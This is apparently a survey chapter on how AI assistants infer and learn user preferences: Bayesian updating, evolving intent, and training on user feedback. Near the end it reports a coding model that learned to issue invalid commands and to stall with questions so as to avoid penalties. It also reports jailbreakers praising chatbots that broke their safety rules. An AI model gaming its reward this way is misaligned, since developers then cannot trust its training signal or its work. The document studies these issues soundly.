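The first column gives the right answer in every case. Treating related pieces of evidence as independent is called double counting, and it affects any method that combines such evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), whose model combines many overlapping indicators of consciousness, illustrates the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. A different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would give him a little more evidence than the second copy, but less than a separate investigation would.

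In the flight example, all the false confidence comes from the description part of the speaker model. With α = 1, the three candidates who want flight A are equally likely to say "the JetBlue flight", so repeating it doesn't change the odds between them. The description part doesn't depend on what is on the screen, so it contributes the same factor every time the user mentions JetBlue, even on different trips. So a traveller who says "JetBlue" out of habit will soon look like someone who cares about nothing else. Lin and colleagues treat sentences as independent in their base models, even though their customers kept mentioning the same features.

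An assistant can double-count the prior too. Lin and colleagues multiply the posterior from the new sentence by the posterior from all the earlier ones, and both contain the prior. This does no harm in their game, where every set of weights starts out equally likely, but it would matter with a realistic prior. If one traveller in 20 likes expensive flights, as in the earlier example, each of the other types starts out about 6 times as likely as that one. Counting the prior twice makes each of them 40 times as likely. The assistant can avoid this by multiplying in only the likelihood of each new sentence.

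Counting each source only once prevents repeated evidence from being overweighted, but it can also discard real information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tested this rule on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in cases with an exact right answer. In one condition, three reports had the same source label but independent errors, so all three deserved some weight. When the models were told to count each source once, their answers in all 744 cases were within 0.001 of the result of using only the first report. The instruction moved their answers further from the exact posterior. An assistant that kept only the first mention of JetBlue would make the same error, because a user who brings up the airline on ten separate trips probably cares about it more than one who mentions it once.

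#### Corrections that belong together

A better solution is to model how the signals depend on each other. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) does this for a person who corrects a robot by pushing it. In its example, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the patch moves it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag, so the person makes a second push to fix this. A robot that treats each push as separate evidence wrongly infers from the first push that the person wants the bag squeezed.

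The method scores the whole sequence of K corrections under each set of weights θ:

D = Σₜ δ^(K−t) R(ξₜ, θ) − γ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²

Here aₜ is the push at step t, ξₜ is the path that results from it and R is the reward of that path. The number δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of older corrections. With δ = 0.5, four corrections have weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The last term subtracts the person's effort. The likelihood of the sequence is then approximately

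exp(D) / exp(D*)

where D* is the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could reach under θ. The comparison with D* is what prevents the misreading. Someone who wants the bag intact but can move only one arm at a time may have no sequence available that avoids squeezing it for a moment, so the squeeze isn't strong evidence against that goal. D* is slow to compute, but the robot can work it out in advance for a range of possible weights.

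People conveyed their goals better to a robot that used this method than to one that treated each correction separately or one that compared only the initial and final paths. This was true in both an online navigation task and an in-person task with robot arms. The method needs a model of what the person can do at each step, which is easier to write for pushes than for sentences.

### What more evidence cannot settle

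Even perfect use of the evidence can leave several sets of weights possible. In the simplest case, the sets differ only in scale, since doubling every weight never changes which flight a user likes best. The flight task has four features with five possible weights each, which allows 624 different users, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. Of these, 80 have weights exactly half those of another user, so choices can distinguish at most 544.

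The scale matters when the assistant has to weigh one person's preferences against something else, such as a travelling companion's wish to leave later, but not when it books flights for that person alone.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an unlimited amount of each kind of evidence would still leave open. They show that comparisons by a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than comparisons by a person who never does. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the options. If mistakes follow the noisy-choice rule, their frequency also shows how much more the person values one option than another. With β = 5, a user who values one flight 0.3 more than another picks it 82% of the time, and a user with doubled weights picks it 95% of the time.

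This works only if the observer already knows β. Skalse and colleagues also warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to match that form perfectly.

#### When the world changes

The same paper proves a result with more practical consequences, about rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Suppose two travellers are considering a connecting flight. One values making the connection at 1 and missing it at −1. The other values making it at 0.9 and missing it at −0.1, so they hardly mind being stranded. If travellers miss the connection 10% of the time, the flight is worth 0.8 on average to each of them:

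0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8

They will make the same choices between this flight and any other as long as the risk stays at 10%. Suppose a strike then raises the risk to 50%. The connecting flight is now worth 0 to the first traveller and 0.4 to the second. If a direct flight is worth 0.3 to both, the first should switch and the second shouldn't. The assistant could not have learned which traveller it was serving from any number of bookings made at the old risk.

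Skalse and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity can be total. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward that fits all the old evidence can assign that action any average value. The result holds only if rewards can depend freely on outcomes, so a designer can avoid it by restricting the form of the reward. Evidence from several environments also helps. A few bookings on routes with riskier connections would distinguish the two travellers, as would a remark such as "I can't afford to miss this meeting".

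#### Bounding the number of surprises

An assistant may not need to identify the weights to serve the user well. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an assistant that faces a series of tasks chosen by someone else. Each task has its own known reward, such as for parking a car, and the user adds a fixed set of hidden preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbours. The assistant proposes what to do. If the proposal falls short of the user's best option by more than a tolerance ε, the user is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour.

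The paper's algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the weights still possible. It acts on the weights at the centre. After a surprise, the demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through that centre, and the algorithm draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left. Because the volume shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, the number of surprises with d weights can never exceed

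2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

however the tasks are chosen. For eight weights and a tolerance of 0.1, with the weights and features on a standard scale, the limit is about 680. A tolerance ten times stricter adds only about 330 more. These are worst-case numbers, for tasks picked to mislead the assistant, and they are far too large to reassure someone who books six flights a year.

The limit applies only to surprises, so the assistant can stay within it without learning the user's goals. If the user faces the same screen every day, the assistant can copy the first demonstration forever without learning why the user wanted that result. When the assistant can choose the tasks, it can add a known bonus to one option and see whether the user switches, halving the range of possible values each time. Because the size of the bonus is known, it also fixes the scale of the weights in this setting. The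 only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward, which never affects a choice.

### Language models that see only choices

The calculations above are easy for a program with four candidates and a fixed list of features. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do something equivalent without being given the formula. It used the five-round flight task, in which flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model sees only which flight the simulated user wanted after each recommendation. After each round, the researchers measured accuracy on 100 new sets of flights without giving the model any feedback on them.

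An exact Bayesian assistant, built for comparison, starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. It picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both one round and five, and random guessing scores 33%. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. People who played the assistant for a subset of 48 users reached 47%.

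Giving Gemma 30 rounds instead of five made no real difference, so a shortage of evidence was not the problem. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, and neither did replacing the flight descriptions with plain numbers. Part of the difficulty was in using preferences once they had been inferred. When the researchers put the exact assistant's conclusions about the user into the prompt, Gemma's direct recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

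These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none were trained to reason at length before answering, so their scores are little evidence of how well the models of late 2026 can do this task. The later training experiments are of more lasting interest because they compare two ways of teaching the same skill.

#### Why guesses teach better than answers

The researchers trained Gemma on 6,240 recorded conversations, ten for each user. In one version, an assistant with perfect knowledge of the user recommended the right flight every time. In the other, the exact Bayesian assistant made the recommendations, including its mistakes. Gemma scored 61% after training on the correct answers and 76% after training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

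The Bayesian assistant is often wrong, yet it is a better teacher than one that always gives the correct answer, probably because the correct answers depend on information that isn't in the conversation. Before the user's first choice, nothing indicates what they like, so a model can't learn to predict the correct flight. After one choice, the best possible inference is right only 58% of the time, so the correct answer contradicts it in about four out of ten conversations. The Bayesian assistant's guesses follow from the choices so far, and a model can learn the rule that connects them.

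Qiu and colleagues checked two other explanations. Mistakes in training data can sometimes stop a model from memorising its examples, so they trained Gemma on correct answers with random errors mixed in 40% of the time, about as often as the Bayesian assistant is wrong. That model reached only 45%. They also tested whether the Bayesian assistant had an unfair advantage because its prior matched the simulated users. When they took the assistant's prior from Gemma's own assumptions about travellers, the trained model still reached 71%, and when they used the opposite of those assumptions, it reached 66%.

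#### Transfer to hotels, shops and real people

The training carried over to tasks that were not part of it. After training on flights alone, Gemma had these scores after five rounds:

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The shopping task used real products with written descriptions, and users wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. An exact Bayesian model is difficult to write for such a task because nobody can list all the possible preferences. This is the main argument for teaching the skill to a language model. Training directly on shopping conversations did better still, at 84%, but developers may not have such data.

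The researchers also collected choices from 500 people who first rated their own preferences. Accuracy fell for the trained models and the exact assistant because people's choices often didn't match their stated preferences. Untrained models did surprisingly well from the start, since most people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve over later rounds.

With these human users, the language models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the exact Bayesian assistant they had learned from. The exact assistant rules out every possible user who wouldn't have made the observed choice, so one careless click can eliminate the true preferences, just as "the cheap one" eliminated the big spender. The trained models had learned an approximate version of this rule and were less affected by such mistakes. An exact assistant with a noisy-choice rule might do as well.

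### What the trained models represent

A model could make good recommendations without keeping track of the user's preferences in any recognisable form. In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined whether the Gemma models from this experiment have "beliefs" about the user's preferences and whether their recommendations depend on those beliefs. They define beliefs as probabilities over the user's preferences that an observer can read from a model's internal activity.

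The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the exact assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. When the other model was wrong, it gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were closer to random.

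To read the models' beliefs, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers called probes to predict the exact assistant's probabilities from the activity in each of Gemma's layers. The probes began to work in the middle layers of both trained models, and they worked better for the model trained on guesses. They could not recover these probabilities from the untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for use, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the user and observed its recommendations. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations in which the user clearly liked, say, high prices, and blended this average into the model's activity in a different conversation. The recommendation should change when the new belief would change the exact assistant's recommendation, and otherwise stay the same. This happened 77% of the time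 for the model trained on guesses and 52% of the time, which is close to chance, for the model trained on correct answers. Blending in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

The researchers also swapped beliefs between the models. When the other model received activity from the model trained on guesses, it improved from 52% to 61%. In the reverse swap, the model trained on guesses fell from 77% to 61%. The two models therefore differ both in how good their beliefs are and in how well they use them, because better beliefs alone didn't bring the weaker model up to 77%.

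The researchers separated the two differences with a last test. They used the exact formula, instead of the model's own last steps, to calculate the best flight from the beliefs they had read from each model.

| Model | Agreement with the exact assistant, own recommendations | Agreement using the model's beliefs and the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

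The model trained on guesses makes recommendations about as good as its beliefs allow, while the other model contains information about the user that its recommendations don't use. This fits an earlier finding by Qiu and colleagues. The untrained Gemma's direct recommendations were 37% accurate, but when they asked it to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculated the best flight from those ratings, accuracy was 48%.

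The evidence that the better model acts on its beliefs is only partial. An edit at a single point had no effect, and the researchers had to change eight layers across 33 tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the edit had any. The model also doesn't seem to compute the posterior step by step, using each round's result as the next round's prior. Agreement with the exact assistant fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers blocked the connections that step-by-step updating wouldn't need, and to 68% when they allowed only the connections needed to combine all the earlier rounds at once. The model probably does something closer to reprocessing the whole history each time, although neither method describes it fully.

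### Goals that arrive in pieces or change

Every calculation so far assumes that the goal stays the same as evidence accumulates. In real conversations, users add details, change their minds and switch tasks, and each of these requires a different update. A new detail is more evidence about the same goal, so the assistant should add it to the existing evidence. A change of mind makes some earlier evidence wrong, and a change of task makes some of it irrelevant.

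Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, measure how well language models handle the three cases. They describe the user's current intent as a task plus a list of details, and define three ways it can change:

- **Reveal:** the user adds a detail. Someone who asked for a restaurant in New York mentions being vegan.
- **Revise:** the user replaces a detail, for example by changing New York to Brooklyn.
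- **Switch:** the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the details carry over.

To get conversations with a known right answer, they work backwards from existing test problems. A language model invents an earlier task that could lead to the original problem and makes up wrong values for some of the problem's details, which the user later corrects. By the last turn, the user's request matches the original problem in every detail, so the original answer key still applies.

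The main test had two changes of each kind, spread over up to seven turns. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school mathematics problems when it received each problem in one message, and 80.5% when the same problems evolved over a conversation. The other eight models' scores on these problems dropped by similar amounts. The next table gives GPT 5.5's scores with each kind of change alone and with all three together.

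| Test | One message | Reveal | Revise | Switch | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% | 46.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Software repairs | 86.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

Switching tasks lowered scores the most in mathematics and database queries. In web research, scores fell most when the user simply revealed the details one at a time, possibly because the model starts searching before it has everything it needs. Adding more kinds of change didn't always lower scores. The last three tests had only 50 to 100 problems each, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Three older or weaker models scored 0% on software repairs in evolving conversations, at least some of them because they used up their allowed tool calls exploring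 the code.

The researchers then tested tracking the user's goal separately from acting on it. After each turn of the mathematics conversations, they asked the older GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two reveals, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. In the database conversations, they gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the user's current intent at every turn. This raised success after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. Losing track of the goal therefore accounts for much of the drop in success, and leftover material from the earlier task may account for the rest.

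The simulated users changed only one thing at a time and announced changes with stock phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Real users often don't announce changes, so the task may be harder outside the test.

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its 256 dialogues on patterns from real user logs, which brings them closer to ordinary conversation. Each dialogue has four tasks, mixed with small talk and requests that need clarification. Later tasks leave out information that appeared earlier or refer to it only with words like "it". None of the 57 models tested completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the dialogues. That figure makes the models look worse than they are, because one failed task fails the whole dialogue. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 78% of first tasks right, 64% of second tasks, 52% of third tasks and 50% of fourth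 tasks. Multiplying these rates gives 13%, close to the 14.5% of dialogues in which it completed all four. The fall from 78% to 50% is more informative, since only the later tasks depend on what came before. Most of the leading models date from 2025.

### How much to remember

An assistant that gives old evidence full weight is slow to notice when a user's goals change. Suppose a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" on ten separate trips, each with the same options as in the first example, and the requests are independent. The assistant considers only two hypotheses, that the user cares only about flying JetBlue or that they care only about price. Each request favours the JetBlue hypothesis by 26 to 1. The user then loses their job and starts asking for "the cheap one", with flights D and E on the screen. Each of these requests favours the price hypothesis by only 3.7 to 1, so the assistant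 needs 25 of them before it considers that hypothesis more likely.

The decay factor that Li and colleagues apply to old corrections can be applied to old sentences in a similar way:

P(θ | u₁, …, uᵢ) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ⱼ P(uⱼ | θ, Mⱼ)^(δ^(i−j))

The assistant uses the likelihood of the latest sentence unchanged, raises the likelihood of the one before it to the power δ, the one before that to the power δ², and so on. With δ = 0.5, it takes two requests for the cheap flight, instead of 25, to change the assistant's conclusion. Decay also limits the damage from double counting, because repeated sentences lose influence as they age.

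With decay, the assistant discards good evidence if the user's tastes haven't changed, and it can never become very sure of anything. The weights 1, δ, δ², ... add up to at most 1/(1 − δ), so with δ = 0.5, all of a user's bookings together count for no more than two sentences at full weight. In the four-candidate example, halving the influence of "the JetBlue flight" once the user says "the cheap one" leaves a 19% probability that the user cares only about cheap flights, compared with 5% without decay.

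Another option is to assume that tastes stay fixed most of the time but occasionally change completely. If the chance of a change between trips is h, the prior for the next trip is

(1 − h) × the last posterior + h × the original prior

With h = 0.05, the assistant in the two-candidate example changes its conclusion only after three requests for the cheap flight. This version also fixes the problem of zero probabilities. The candidate who likes expensive flights, whom "the cheap one" had eliminated, now has a probability of 0.05 × 0.25, or about 1%.

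Both formulas treat all the evidence alike, but people's preferences don't all change at the same rate. Someone who says once that they use a wheelchair shouldn't have to repeat it after ten bookings, but a request for a late departure may no longer apply the next morning. In the restaurant example, when the user changes New York to Brooklyn, the assistant should replace the city and keep the vegan diet. A system that stores each detail separately can do this, but it has to determine which details a new sentence replaces.

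A user's first departure from habit isn't enough to tell whether the change will last. When a traveller who has always asked for JetBlue suddenly asks for "the cheap one", they may have less money from now on, or they may be paying for this one ticket themselves. Today's booking is the same either way, but next month's depends on which explanation is right.

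## Training language models on what users say next

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The reply judges the last answer and also gives an instruction for the next one. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) calls the judgement an evaluative signal, which becomes one score for the whole answer. It calls the instruction a directive signal, which can apply to individual words.

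When a model updates its beliefs within a conversation, only the current user benefits. Training on users' replies changes the model itself, so that the next person who asks for YES or NO gets a one-word answer on the first try.

Chat logs contain many of these replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages asked for another attempt and included feedback, while 1.25% were praise. Nearly all the others opened a conversation or made a new request. Unlike CerealBar players, chat users don't have to press a button to give this kind of feedback, but nobody has labelled what their replies mean.

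### Scoring the same answer twice

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get a training signal from the model's own understanding of the reply. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation x and writes an answer y. The user replies with o.
2. The same model reads x again, this time with o added as a future message that should guide its answer. It doesn't write anything new. It only works out how probable each token of the old answer y now is.
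3. For each token yᵢ, the method compares the two probabilities:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

4. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens). Tokens with a positive Aᵢ become more probable when the model hasn't seen the reply, and tokens with a negative Aᵢ become less probable.

The update has the same form as the one for CerealBar's follower, with the log-ratio in place of a reward of +1 or −1. Suppose the model gives these probabilities in the YES/NO example:

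| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

The comma is penalized most, because the answer should have stopped there. After the comma, a full sentence is likely to follow whether or not the complaint is in the model's input, so the later words are penalized only a little. A single bad score for the whole answer would also have made "YES" less probable, although the user wanted "YES".

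The method needs no reward model or stronger model, but it does need a model that can interpret the reply. According to *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), self-distillation can make an agent worse if the extra information is the text of a complete successful attempt, because the scores then reward copying that attempt instead of making the right decision at each step.

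Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the log-ratio to the user's hidden reward function r. They assume that users choose replies by the noisy-choice rule and that adding a reply to the prompt works like Bayes' rule. The log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over possible replies, then equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where Z is a normalising term. But Z also depends on the answer, so a higher log-ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher reward. If every possible reply to an answer had a reward of 5, log Z would also be 5, and the log-ratio would average 0 however much the user liked the answer.

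#### Results on real and simulated users

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 replies from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback. They trained another copy on the same number of replies from randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
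| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and they almost disappear with random conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. These gains don't come from copying ChatGPT's answers in the logs. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

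Simulated users with fixed tastes produced much larger effects. For a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners, a judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 replies and over 95% after 200. When the user's taste was reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. But the program playing the user also judged the results, and it was told to comment only on its assigned taste, so every reply was relevant. Real users would provide this much evidence far more slowly.

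### Training on a better answer

Unlike SDPO, most other methods generate a better answer and then train the model to prefer it. Jin and colleagues' reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) has two versions. In the version with user-guided rewrites, the model revises its answer based on the user's complaint, and the rewrite y⁺ is paired with the original y⁻ as the preferred answer. The version with user-based rewards covers requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the pair.

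Both versions also use the user's history. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short persona, such as someone who likes answers with statistics. The persona is part of the prompt during training, and the reward model reads it too. Training then minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where all the probabilities depend on the conversation and the persona, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and σ turns a number into a probability. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the noisy-choice rule for comparisons with β log(π/π₀) as the reward.

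To test RLHI, Jin and colleagues held out the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one, taking the user's history into account. Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 54.9% after training on user-guided rewrites, with the persona in its prompt. A model trained on rewrites made without the complaint or the old answer won 47.3%, so about two thirds of the gain doesn't depend on what users said next. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time.

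#### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on users' complaints, which are more common than thanks. It reports signs of dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations behind WildFeedback and signs of satisfaction in 5%. The method treats the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one, has the current model write a new answer as the preferred one, and trains on the pair with DPO. It then repeats the process with the updated model. The method doesn't check that the new answer is better than the old one.

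After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests. Training with SPIN instead, which teaches the model to prefer answers users liked over its own new ones, lowered the score to 37.9. The liked answers came from older ChatGPT models, so a newer model may have had little to learn from them.

DRIFT uses complaints mainly to find bad answers to train the model away from, and their content seems to matter little. The prompt for the new answer normally includes the complaint, but leaving it out made only a small difference. The method also worked on a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, had scored the answers.

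#### Feedback that is absent at test time

A model can become good at using criticism without improving its first attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), Song, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over whole conversations improved answers written after feedback but did little for answers written without it, which are the ones a new user sees.

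Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) provides written criticism only during training. In its self-distillation version, the model answers, receives criticism and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely given only the original request. Each update is weighted by the second answer's reward minus the average reward of first answers.

The choice of average affects how much the model learns. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four are right after criticism. Each success earns 1 − 1 = 0 if the average second attempt is subtracted, so the model learns nothing, but 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if the average first attempt is subtracted.

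In another version, the model also learns to predict the criticism. Both versions beat standard reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. However, they need a reward for each answer, which chat logs don't contain.

### How noisy the replies are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users' replies reveal a lot about them but are an unreliable basis for training. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints from two datasets, WildChat and LMSYS, though many LMSYS users were testing chatbots rather than using them. GPT-4o-mini answered each request again, either from the request alone or with the old answer and the complaint included. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers.

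| Model and source | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint usually helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered every score on the longer and harder WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes follows the stated instructions less closely. The old answers may also have been a bad starting point, because they came from weaker models than GPT-4o-mini.

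Praise was rare, and in LMSYS it often came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and thanked it when it complied. A method that rewards praised answers would train the chatbot to keep breaking those rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't tell such users from honest ones either.

In a later study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that users' replies are useful but that researchers measure their value poorly. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70% to 89%, and the share that Qwen3-8B fixed from 26% to 53%. They then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger Gemini model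 which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen3-8B's.

The judge was given the request but not the complaint, so in real conversations it may not have had enough information to identify what the user wanted changed. That explanation doesn't apply to a second set of answers, in which the researchers planted errors, such as a database command that deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The judge still missed the better revision of Gemini Flash's answers 45% of the time. The evidence from real conversations is also weaker because the program that checked whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human reviewers in those conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

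Biased judging probably explains part of what Liu and colleagues found, but not all of it, because GPT-4 graded both of their benchmarks and complaints helped on one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions, not training. Jin and colleagues did test training, and their method gained 23.4 points with a filter that removed bad rewrites and low-quality requests, but only 2.5 without it. The replies contain useful information, but most of the benefit depends on choosing which ones to learn from.

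### A new wish mistaken for a complaint

A traveller who receives a list of flights and writes "is there an earlier one?" may be unhappy with the list or may have just thought of a morning meeting. Researchers differ on when such a follow-up counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, and by their labels 30 of 34 second messages in a WildChat sample contained feedback. In the study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled under half of all follow-up messages as praise or another attempt at the same request.

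Users' own reports show how hard the distinction is. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They tried to detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. On their measure, guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. The best classifier that read only the next message scored 33.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% with that message alone and 19.9% when it could also read the chatbot's answer. In one case, a user received advice about a search function and then pasted in a line of code about displaying results. The GPT models classified the change of topic as dissatisfaction, although the user had reported none.

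SDPO deals well with follow-ups unrelated to the answer. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the log-ratios stay close to zero. SDPO has more trouble with new requests about the same answer. When a user asked for a draft in a formal tone, words like "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative scores. Those scores are right if the user wanted a formal email all along, but wrong if they wanted a second version for their boss. RLHI relies on labels to separate new requests from repeated attempts before training, so it depends on how accurate those labels are. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini sorted messages into praise, complaints and neither with only 55% accuracy.

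### Silence mistaken for approval

A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Because silence is ambiguous, SDPO and DRIFT don't use it as a training signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 WildFeedback conversations because they ended after one answer. RLHI's user-based rewards do use requests with no follow-up, but the score comes from a reward model and the user's persona, not from the lack of a complaint.

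Ignoring missing feedback becomes risky when a model can influence whether it gets feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes training Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, on users' responses, with a new version as often as every five hours. At first the team discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command. The model then began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because these never received a penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

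Cursor can also observe what users do when they say nothing. A programmer keeping the model's code is some evidence of approval, and better evidence than silence. In a comparison with live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

### One user's taste taught to everyone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction suits this user, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each piece of feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions.

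This filter protects other users but discards the information the reply gives about the vegan. Pooling all replies doesn't solve this, because it favours the majority. Jin and colleagues found that 60% of 5,000 WildChat users seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24% beginner-level ones, so a model trained on everyone's replies would tend to write for experts.

RLHI includes the user's persona in the prompt, so the model can learn that a correction suits a certain kind of user. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. When the rewrite-trained model answered new requests, including the persona raised its personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5% but lowered its instruction-following score from 45.5% to 44.5%.

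Another option is to leave the shared model unchanged and store each user's taste separately. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, record the model's internal activity while it writes its first answer and again while it writes the answer after the user's feedback. They average the difference between the two over all of a user's conversations:

v = (1/S) Σₛ (activity after feedback − activity before feedback)

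where S is the number of conversations. When the same user asks something new, the method adds a multiple of v to the model's activity. Changes of topic differ from one conversation to the next and should largely cancel out in the average, while a repeated request for shorter answers should remain. The method therefore also reduces the risk of mistaking a single new wish for a lasting preference.

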